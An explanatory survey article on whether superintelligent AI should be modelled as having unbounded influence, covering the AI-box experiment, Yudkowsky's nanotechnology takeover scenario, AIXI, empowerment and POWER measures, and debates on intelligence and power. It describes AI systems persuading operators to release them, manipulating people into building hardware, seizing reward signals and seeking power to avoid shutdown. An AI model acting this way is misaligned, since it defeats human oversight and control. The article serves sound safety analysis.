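# Whether advanced AI agents should be modelled as having unbounded influence over their environment

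## The assumption and three ways to read it

Writers on AI safety have often assumed that a machine far more intelligent than any person could bring about almost any outcome it wanted, and that people could do little to prevent this. This assumption appears in forecasts, in proposals for building such machines, and in the simplified models researchers use to reason about them. It serves a different purpose in each, and some of the disagreement about whether it is reasonable comes from treating those purposes as the same.

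An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Its *environment* is everything those actions can affect, which for an AI system includes the people who read its output. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length plan for AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) used the thermostat as a classic example of goal-directed behaviour. The thermostat turns on the air conditioning when a room reaches 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating when it falls to 72, which steers the room towards 73. On a hot enough day the temperature still rises past 75, but the room stays cooler than it would without the thermostat.

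*Influence* is how far an agent's choice of action changes what happens in its environment. Even on the hot day, the thermostat has some influence over the room's temperature, but it has none over the price of electricity, partly because it has very few *affordances*. These are the actions and channels open to an agent, which for an AI system might include software tools, network access, money or people who listen. A thermostat has two switches, and a cleverer one would have the same two unless it found a way to use them to obtain more. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns that exception.

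A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, quotes a similar idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he expected it to design still better machines in an "intelligence explosion".

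Neither definition mentions power over the world, though some others include it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), for example, treats machine intelligence as "optimal goal fulfillment in a wide variety of environments", so a superintelligence is by definition very good at getting what it wants. The open question is then whether anything could meet the definition. If superintelligence is instead defined by performance on cognitive tasks, we can ask directly whether thinking better than people brings the ability to control what happens.

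### What the early writers claimed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called MIRI, gave the assumption much of its early form. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would have, "at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky based this claim on the expectation that such an AI would improve itself very quickly and then develop molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things from individual atoms and molecules. Yudkowsky also noted that an entity might have absolute physical power and never use it, so the assumption is only about what an agent could do.

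A year later the claims extended to human minds. Some people had proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky replied through a character in a dialogue, on a 2002 web page about the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The character says that a mind both faster and better than ours "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", which the same page calls a "very strong claim". In a mailing-list post that July, Yudkowsky asserted that the AI "could hack into the surrounding humans mentally" even if digital and physical security held. Two days later Yudkowsky said that one reason for keeping the transcripts secret was to stop anyone else learning "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer). The essay *Shut up and do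 the impossible!* (2008) dropped the "probably" and gave Yudkowsky's "standard reply" to proposals for sealed hardware as "a superintelligence will simply persuade you to let it out".

The fullest statement from these years is Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. It describes one way an AI could gain physical power. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and finds "at least one human" whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, and stressed that it was only a human's idea of a fast route. He added that an AI with nanotechnology "could (potentially) rewrite the solar system unopposed". This scenario requires less influence over people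 than the 2002 remarks do, because one gullible or bribable person with an internet connection is enough.

The chapter also contains the phrase "AIs have magic", which Yudkowsky lists among "unreliable metaphors". Magic here means power whose workings the observer cannot follow, as a wolf cannot understand how a gun works, although the phrase sounds like a claim of omnipotence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014), supporting it with a list of "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom hedged the central conclusion. As John Danaher reconstructs it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future. That power would come from a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for enough superiority for one actor to achieve complete world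 domination. This is power relative to rivals, and even a world dictator cannot bring about every outcome they want. Bostrom was blunter about containment. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that nobody should expect to keep "a super-intelligent genie locked up in its bottle" even for a short time, since human beings are not secure systems.

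None of these claims amounts to unlimited influence. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which imagines a superintelligence thinking of general relativity after three webcam frames of a falling apple, grants that a finite amount of data limits what any mind can infer. It objects to the assumption that this limit must be of a familiar size. A supernova's power output is also bounded, Yudkowsky noted, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect against one. The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* also limits the problems it expects a friendly AI with nanotechnology to solve to those that yield to creative thought or the rearrangement of matter. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky put the forecast more cautiously still, as a possibility of AIs "achieving large absolute differences of capability".

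Yudkowsky and Bostrom did assert that such an AI would have influence far beyond anything people could resist. Yudkowsky was also reluctant to say where the limit lies, writing in *That Alien Message* that he did not trust his own judgement about what such minds could not do. Readers can easily mistake that reluctance for a claim that there is no limit. Literal versions of that claim do exist at the margins. *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, a 2024 conference presentation that recasts AI safety in theological terms, equates superintelligence with omniscience. More often the assumption is unstated. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observed that people often implicitly take the power of a superintelligence to be "practically unbounded".

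In the sense worth arguing about, *unbounded influence* is the assumption that an agent could bring about any outcome of practical interest. The speed of light does not refute this assumption, because an agent that cannot exceed it could still bring about any such outcome.

### Prediction, worst case and idealisation

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming "arbitrarily large potential jumps for intelligence": the assumption is conservative, it discourages proposals to build AI without really understanding it, and Yudkowsky thought large jumps were probable in the real world. Only the third reason concerns whether the jumps will happen. The first two are reasons for acting as if they might, and would still carry some weight with a reader who thought them unlikely. Claims about influence can be divided in the same way.

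Read as a *prediction*, the assumption is that sufficiently advanced AI agents, once people build them, will be able to bring about any outcome of practical interest. Evidence can make this claim more or less probable. *Creating Friendly AI* makes a similar prediction when it calls an extremely powerful AI, produced by very rapid self-improvement, "actually the most likely scenario".

As a *worst-case assumption*, it is something designers suppose so that a design stays safe even if the supposition is true. They need not think it true, or even likely. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue plays safe by assuming half the expected number of drivers, while the engineer plays safe by assuming ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both assumptions are sensible, although they contradict each other and neither is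 anyone's best guess. The 2008 chapter applies the engineer's approach to AI in the sentence "Absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption". The omnipotence test, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, is a more extreme version. It requires that an AI remain safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could ordain any outcome.

As an *idealisation*, the assumption is a deliberately false simplification that makes another problem easier to analyse, as when a physics teacher leaves out friction. To show how hard it is to write down what people value, Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an "unstoppably powerful genie" that enforces whatever moral principles it is given, with great precision, throughout the universe. Given the principle that pleasure is the only good, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop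 of the most pleasurable experience possible. Because the genie is powerful enough to carry out any principle, a horrible result must be due to the principle rather than weak execution.

Formal models of agents often make a similar but less obvious idealisation. Muehlhauser and Helm point out in a footnote that the AI researcher Shane Legg's formal definition of intelligence treats the agent as separate from its environment, and so leaves out the physical limits on the agent's computation and the resources it uses.

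### One sentence, read three ways

The sentence "the AI could talk its operators into anything" is an example of the assumption that an AI has unbounded influence. Operators are the people who run a system and can grant it permissions or shut it down.

Anyone who offers this as a prediction needs evidence about people and machines. Experiments could measure how often existing systems change what people believe or do, how the rate grows as systems improve, and how far it falls when complying requires a sacrifice, when listeners expect manipulation, or when they can consult a colleague first. The AI-box role-plays provide little support; Yudkowsky called their results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because "anything" covers every request, the prediction would be false if the operators steadily refused even one request from a system trying its best.

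Hardly anyone would defend it in that form. A version worth testing concerns rates, perhaps that a superintelligent system could get most operators to grant most of the permissions it wants within a few days of conversation. Contrary evidence would gradually weaken that claim. People's success in refusing today's systems does not settle what a much more capable system could do, but someone who dismisses every refusal for that reason is no longer making a prediction that any evidence could count against before such a system exists.

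An engineer who adopts the sentence as a worst-case assumption can accept all the experimental results and still keep the assumption. Suppose the plan for a new system relies on an operator who reviews its requests and rejects the dangerous ones. Under the assumption, that review provides no protection, so the engineer needs either a system that does not try to manipulate its reviewers or an arrangement in which no operator can grant the dangerous permission. Proof that operators usually refuse would not change this reasoning, because a worst-case design has to be safe even when they don't.

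One could defeat the worst-case assumption by showing that no workable design meets it, or that the drawbacks of meeting it outweigh the extra safety. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that one can always make assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". The assumption can also make a system less safe. An engineer who assumes the operators' judgement will fail might drop human review, which would have stopped an AI that was mediocre at persuasion. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky allows for this kind of reversal with the speed of AI progress: where slow progress is the safer assumption, a plan must also survive an AI that "lingers at a near-human stage for years".

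Finally, a theorist may use the sentence while knowing it is false. Suppose the question is what an AI would do if its training rewarded it for its operators' approval. In a model where the AI can win approval for anything without giving anything up, approval no longer depends on the quality of its work. The theorist can check such a model by putting the operators' resistance back in and seeing whether the conclusion survives. Here it mostly does, because an AI whose persuasion works only some of the time still gains by persuading wherever that is easier than doing good work. The problem becomes smaller but remains.

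Other conclusions from the same model would not hold without the simplifying assumption. An AI that gets its way at once has no reason to bargain, hide its aims or wait for a better moment, so a forecast that real systems will do none of these things would only repeat the assumption. Measurements of how easily people are persuaded also matter to the theorist, but only as a guide to how much resistance to add back to the model.

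### Sliding from one reading to another

A writer can hold all three readings at once without contradiction, but it is a mistake to treat support for one as support for another. Muehlhauser and Helm do this with the genie. After using it to isolate the problem of specifying values, they write that the scenario "is analogous to the intelligence explosion scenario predicted by Good and others". They name two properties that the genie and the machine share, "superpower" and "literalness". They report that some people expect a real machine to be powerful enough to transform the matter and energy within its reach, and add that it "could trivially develop" self-replicating nanotechnology. Within a page, they have gone from stipulating the genie's power to describing it as a trait of a machine that people expect to exist. The thought experiment can't support that expectation, because the power was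 one of its premises.

At least one careful reader, Danaher, took the genie as an argument about what will happen. His article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site presents the thought experiment as a way of making a version of the "Doomsday Argument", the case that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Helm say openly that they are drawing an analogy, and they cite other work for the forecast itself. Their point about human values would hold even if no machine ever came near the genie's power, because a principle that goes horribly wrong when executed perfectly is flawed anyway. The forecast of catastrophe needs a separate argument that real machines would come close enough to the genie for the flaw to be fatal.

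## What "unbounded" can mean and how influence is measured

"Unbounded" can describe an AI agent's computation (how much it can calculate before acting), its knowledge of its environment, the actions available to it, or their effects on the world. The genie in Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment is unlimited in all four. But an agent can be unlimited in one and severely limited in the next, so an argument from unlimited computation to unlimited effects needs to support three steps, from computation to knowledge, from knowledge to available actions, and from those actions to their effects.

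### Unlimited computation and what an agent can know

The best-known agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, a mathematical model that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that AIXI's major drawback is that it is incomputable, meaning no program on a real computer could carry out its calculation exactly.

In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI is not given the process that produces the observations and rewards, so it considers every computer program that could produce them. Shorter programs start with more weight. A ten-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with what it has seen, calculates the reward each possible plan would bring under each remaining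 program, and begins the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

Yudkowsky (2015) called AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents, an unrealistic case that one has to understand before the complicated ones. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve any ordinary problem that a person or an intergalactic civilisation could, and that if it existed, it would be "something that could tear apart a god like tinfoil".

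Yet AIXI can act only by choosing from a fixed set of outputs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analysed a version with finite sets of actions and observations. If the only actions are 0 and 1, AIXI outputs a 0 or a 1 in each cycle, and the effect depends on what that output controls. If it could only switch a lamp on and off in a sealed, empty room, it would not tear anything apart. If someone could see the lamp, AIXI might flash messages in Morse code, and its influence would then depend on how that person responded.

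Unlimited computation does not guarantee knowledge either. No calculation can determine which way up a coin has landed in a closed box, and an agent that could open the box might never do so. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can similarly fail to test a false belief. Its starting weights depend on the language in which the programs are written, and a bad choice of language could make AIXI start out about 91 percent sure that departing from some routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as AIXI keeps to the routine, it would observe the same things whether or not the punishment existed, so its observations cannot lower the 91 percent. If the best possible reward is 1, AIXI values departing from the routine at about 0.09 at most. It will therefore keep to the routine whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so, and it will never discover that the punishment does not exist.

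This failure occurs only when the starting point is badly chosen, and extra exploration can alleviate it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a recent treatment of AIXI-like agents, suggests one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. By trying things, the agent gains knowledge that more calculation alone would not have supplied.

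The same result weakens the claim in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is "the most intelligent agent". That claim rests on a score that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built with one choice of language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses another.

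### From knowledge to actions, and from actions to effects

An agent could know everything about its environment and still have no way to use that knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on three factors: intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), goal-directedness (how far the system acts in pursuit of goals) and affordances (its means of acting on the world). The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, which causes almost complete paralysis. On its account, this person may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they cannot act on the world at all.

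The example is slightly too strong, because most people with the condition can still move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant read out the alphabet. His affordances were tiny, but they included the assistant, who was willing to write down the letters.

Dividing agency like this gives developers several ways to make a system less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing its knowledge to one field, reducing the range of its actions or limiting how far ahead it can plan. They also propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Of the three factors, goal-directedness has the least to do with how much influence a system could have. It mainly affects whether the system would use that influence and for what purpose.

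Their definition of affordances refers to an AI's "possible actions and thus capacity to create desired outcomes", but having many possible actions does not imply that capacity. An agent that can write text of any length has infinitely many possible actions, but none of them gives it any influence if nobody ever reads the text and no machine acts on it.

Even actions that have effects may not bring about the outcome the agent wants, because others can respond. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players could fill the nine squares in only 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer can examine every possible game. A perfect player has all the computation it could use, knows the rules and the position completely, and can make any legal move, yet it can do no better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Hutter reported in 2012 that an approximation of AIXI had learned to play the game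 by trial and error, without being told the rules, but full AIXI would face the same limit.

A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe might distract its opponent or offer a bribe, but the rules of the game leave those actions out. In real settings people often cannot list every available action in advance, which is part of what makes a domain "rich". Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. Internet access adds many more. They point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so an AI that acts only online is less restricted than it may sound.

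None of the four kinds of unboundedness implies the next, but more of one can help an agent gain more of another. Computation helps it choose informative experiments, and knowing about a software flaw may let it use a machine it could not use before. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI without robots could pay people to carry out tasks, or hack critical infrastructure. Whether an agent could continue this way until few outcomes were beyond its influence is an empirical question.

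### Unbounded analysis

Technical work on AI safety often deliberately assumes unlimited computation. In the explanatory article *unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky uses that phrase to mean working out how a program would behave with an impossibly large amount of computing power. The aim is to solve a problem under that assumption before looking for a practical method.

His main example is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, but no real computer could complete it. Shannon then turned to practical shortcuts, such as searching only a few moves ahead and counting the pieces left on each side. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

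Yudkowsky contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that it hid a human player. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from the ones before. Poe lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and a faster machine would not have given it to him. Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what solving it involves.

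Yudkowsky gives other reasons for working this way. If a specification is complete, its author can't say afterwards that they meant something else. Once Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, for example, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal. Very capable agents may come closer to ideal behaviour than weak ones, whose mistakes reflect the details of their programming. Some problems that might arise in advanced AI are hard to reproduce in the programs people can run.

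He distinguishes unlimited computation from a set of simplifications he calls "unrealism". An unrealistic agent may know its environment perfectly, be able to simulate all of it, act in turns while the world stays still, or be separate from the world except for its inputs and outputs. A tic-tac-toe program is unrealistic in all these ways and runs on a cheap phone. AIXI also acts in turns and is separate from the world, but it has unlimited computation and has to learn about its environment.

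That last simplification, which Legg's definition of intelligence shares, matters most for influence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that real agents are part of the world they are trying to change. AIXI's set of outputs is complete by definition, but a physical computer also draws power and gives off heat, so its designers' list of outputs may leave something out. The computer can also be switched off, moved or damaged, which AIXI's definition doesn't account for.

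Yudkowsky warns that nobody can run the code in an unbounded analysis, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed, and that results from unrealistic set-ups may not apply to real systems. He also describes two ways such work can fail to address the problem it set out to solve, and says a warning sign of both is that the paper was too easy to write. The first is to simplify away the hard part. Suppose we want to know how an AI could safely design a successor at least as capable as itself. If we assume that it can simulate the successor exactly, the answer is easy, but the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, so the answer no longer addresses the original question. The second is to put the hard part into a "residual term". For example, someone might extend AIXI to cover actions that damage its own hardware by adding a symbol for "the value of all such effects", with no method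 for calculating it.

Someone modelling influence can make the first mistake by stipulating the AI's power, as with the genie, and the second by representing "manipulation" with a single unexplained term. Unlimited computation also does not imply unlimited influence. With unlimited computation, Shannon's program would play perfect chess but do nothing else, and the computationally unlimited attackers that cryptographers study still see only the messages they intercept.

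### Empowerment

If the link between actions and effects can be weak, a measure of its strength would help. One such measure, *empowerment*, dates from 2005 and comes from research on what might motivate animals and robots that have no specific task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

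Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state of the world as the agent's sensors register it, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; S′) is the *mutual information* between A and S′, or how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′, measured in bits. A fair coin toss contains one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities contains log₂ n bits. Engineers call the maximum of I(A; S′) over all choices of p(a) the *channel capacity*, and use it to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. In empowerment, the channel is the world between the agent's actions and its sensors. Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do, even if the agent never does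 it.

If an agent has four buttons and each reliably produces a different result, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits per step. Faster computation cannot raise this figure, because a choice among four buttons contains at most 2 bits of information, and the result cannot carry more than that about the choice.

If two of the buttons do the same thing, the agent can produce only three distinct results, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Pressing all four equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because the shared result would come up half the time. The agent reaches the maximum by pressing each duplicate button half as often as each of the others.

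Unreliable controls reduce empowerment further. If the original four buttons fail at random half the time, and a failure visibly leaves everything as it was, empowerment is 1 bit. If the result is random and doesn't depend on which button the agent presses, empowerment is zero, however dramatic the result is.

Knowledge can increase an agent's empowerment, up to the ceiling. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, and an electrician tossed a coin to decide which was which. An agent that doesn't know the result has zero bits of empowerment over the lamp, because each button is as likely to turn it on as off. Once the agent learns the result, it has 1 bit, and learning more about the wiring can't increase that. Salge and colleagues describe the general rule that an agent's average empowerment never falls, and may rise, when it can better tell which situation it is in.

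The ceiling rises with time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) puts it at T × log₂ of the number of actions over T steps. Ten steps with four buttons allow up to 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million outcomes. Agents often fall well short of this because many sequences of actions end in the same place. Salge and colleagues discuss a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In five steps it has 3,125 possible sequences (11.6 bits), but even on a grid without walls these lead to only 61 different squares (5.9 bits).

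### POWER

Empowerment counts the results an agent can produce without asking whether they are any use to it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure called POWER that starts from goals. They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state of the world. POWER is roughly the reward an agent could obtain from where it is now, averaged over many possible goals:

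POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward an agent could collect from state s under the reward function R. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front turns the total into roughly an average per step.

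Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets whatever reward that state has, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there can pick the better of the two, which raises the average to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of an agent that can settle in any of n states approaches n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues proved that POWER can't exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. An agent reaches that limit if it can get to any state in a single step and stay there. This is about as close as the framework comes to unbounded influence, though it covers only the states in the model.

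POWER assumes that the agent behaves optimally, and therefore that it has unlimited computation and knowledge. Turner and colleagues saw that this gives odd results. It would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some choice of numbers would win it. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but it can reach two of them only by finding a single correct action among 10^(10^10). With the random rewards above, its POWER is 5/6. An agent that knows about only the three easy states can achieve 3/4, and one that acts at random gets 1/2. The environment is the same in all three cases, so the differences here come entirely from what the agent has worked out.

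The paper is better known for its theorem that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding being shut down. Turner and colleagues say this does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem also concerns which options an optimal agent would choose, and does not establish how many options a real agent would have.

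### Which outcomes count

Neither measure accounts for how much an outcome matters. Suppose an AI agent controls a switch that opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. Its two actions give it 1 bit of empowerment. A second agent writes a 1,000-word document, choosing each word from a list of 100,000, and saves it where nobody will ever read it. If the file's contents count as part of the later state, the second agent has about 16,600 bits of empowerment, yet the first is far more dangerous. Information limits how precisely an agent can correct for disturbances, but not how much damage a single choice can do.

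POWER has the same problem if every state gets an independent random reward. The agent at the dam can choose between two lasting states, which gives it a POWER of 2/3. An agent that can leave a file in any of 1,000 lasting versions has a POWER of about 0.999, even though nobody cares which version it leaves.

A partial remedy is to decide which features of the world matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, defines empowerment using a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state an agent is trying to control. If we choose a sensor that registers the town and ignores the unread file, the second agent's empowerment drops to zero. For POWER, we could give more weight to goals that concern the town. The ranking is then sensible, but only because we chose beforehand what is important.

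Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed how badly the choice can go wrong without that step. In their example, a robot chooses between two ways of helping a person who has one of four goals. The first gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps they can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives them 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets them reach any of the four goals at any step, which allows only 13 possible courses of events (four goals at three possible times, plus never arriving), or about 3.70 bits. A robot trying to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless board, and adding more switches would increase the board's advantage.

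The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so there were no useless switches to inflate empowerment. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how likely the person was to achieve each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so empowerment was only a rough guide to what the person could achieve.

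To compute the second score, one lists the outcomes of interest and estimates how likely the agent would be to bring about each one if it tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this to people an AI is supposed to help, but it also works for the AI itself. Unbounded influence would mean a probability close to 1 for every outcome of practical interest. Estimating those probabilities for a real system would require a model of how people, institutions and other machines would respond to it, which a calculation in bits does not provide.

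## The argument that greater intelligence brings nearly unlimited power

Nobody has a model detailed enough to calculate what a superintelligence could bring about in the real world. People who predict that it would have nearly unlimited influence rely on a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cognition is far from the best that is possible.
2. People control the planet because of their cognition.
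3. The real world offers too many options, and people understand too little of it, for anyone to list every way of gaining power.
4. A mind much better than ours would therefore find ways of gaining power that we could neither foresee nor block.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI have defended versions of this argument. Most objections apply to only one of its steps, and can refute that step without refuting the others.

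### How far a mind could exceed ours

Carlsmith (2021) wrote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip goes through about two billion cycles a second. Engineers can also copy or edit software far more easily than they can alter a brain.

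MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, adds evidence from games. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional Go player to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to become far stronger than any person, without studying human games. Progress was slower in chess, where programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. In both games, though, machines went well past the best human players.

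In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that nobody knows how processing speed or memory size relates to intelligence. He wrote that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same things given more time.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replied that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. AI scientists thinking a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. *The Problem* assumes a speed-up of ten thousand and infers that an AI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. It then concedes that tests take time, just as a car that is a hundred times faster won't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. This undermines the figure, because ten thousand weeks (about two hundred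 years) of thought would produce two hundred years of progress only if thinking was all that held science back. MIRI expects an AI to need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do, by planning carefully and running simulations.

How much better than people a machine could be also depends on the task. Grace uses *headroom* to mean the gap between human performance and the best performance possible. There is little headroom in solving a Rubik's cube reliably, or in designing forks, which Grace thinks are already 95 percent as good as they can be. There may also be little in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, because they are too hard for people or machines to predict far ahead. There is probably a lot in tasks where thinking time limits people, or where they use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have plenty of headroom,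 "but it isn't obvious".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will far surpass people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that speed is decisive in chess but irrelevant in most other areas, and that some tasks, such as forecasting elections, involve so much chance that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They also say that AI should be compared with people who use AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the image generators of late 2022.

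This comparison is reassuring only if the people's AI tools serve their interests and the people still contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. If the same became true of military planning, a general with an AI adviser could match the AI only by following its advice, which would give no protection against that AI.

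The claim that minds much better than ours are possible is therefore the most secure part of the argument. But it does not show how much better they would be at the tasks that bring power, such as winning allies or running an organisation.

### Where human control came from

Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that humanity owes its dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a web page for the later book of the same name, draws the usual conclusion that our fate would come to depend on a machine that surpassed us, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

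Carlsmith, who shares much of Bostrom's concern, calls the version of this argument about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Davis made the same objection to Bostrom's book, pointing out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity came before humanity's huge gain in power, while the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over us to a person's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse.

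MIRI replied in 2015 that an AI thinking a million times faster than people would have a far larger advantage than an elephant has over a mouse. Evolution could not easily have produced brains with that kind of advantage, so we can infer little from their absence in nature about what they could do. This is a fair response to the elephant example, but it also weakens the comparison between gorillas and people, which likewise relies on a difference between animals to predict what machines could do.

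A rival explanation of human dominance is that people became powerful by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water might take Alice a day of hard work, but Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of the many people who lived in the time between them. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that one person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

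If this explanation is right, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As Grace remarks, it remained a large job even after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a bigger share of the technology everyone uses, but does not get technology twice as good.

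Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They credit the enormous growth in human power to knowledge, tools and technology, because modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. They also separate two steps that people tend to merge when they talk about "superintelligence": an AI's capabilities might give it power, and that power might lead to people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene at the first step by limiting the power that a capable system acquires.

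Bostrom's essay accepts that technology played a role, but argues that brains made its accumulation possible and that every invention had to pass through a human mind. Readers debated this in the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 guide that Grace wrote for a reading group on Bostrom's book. One wrote that the abilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another asked why, in that case, Stone Age people had spread across the planet when chimpanzees had not. Both observations fit the view that human power required human cognition, but that most of that power developed only as knowledge accumulated over many thousands of years.

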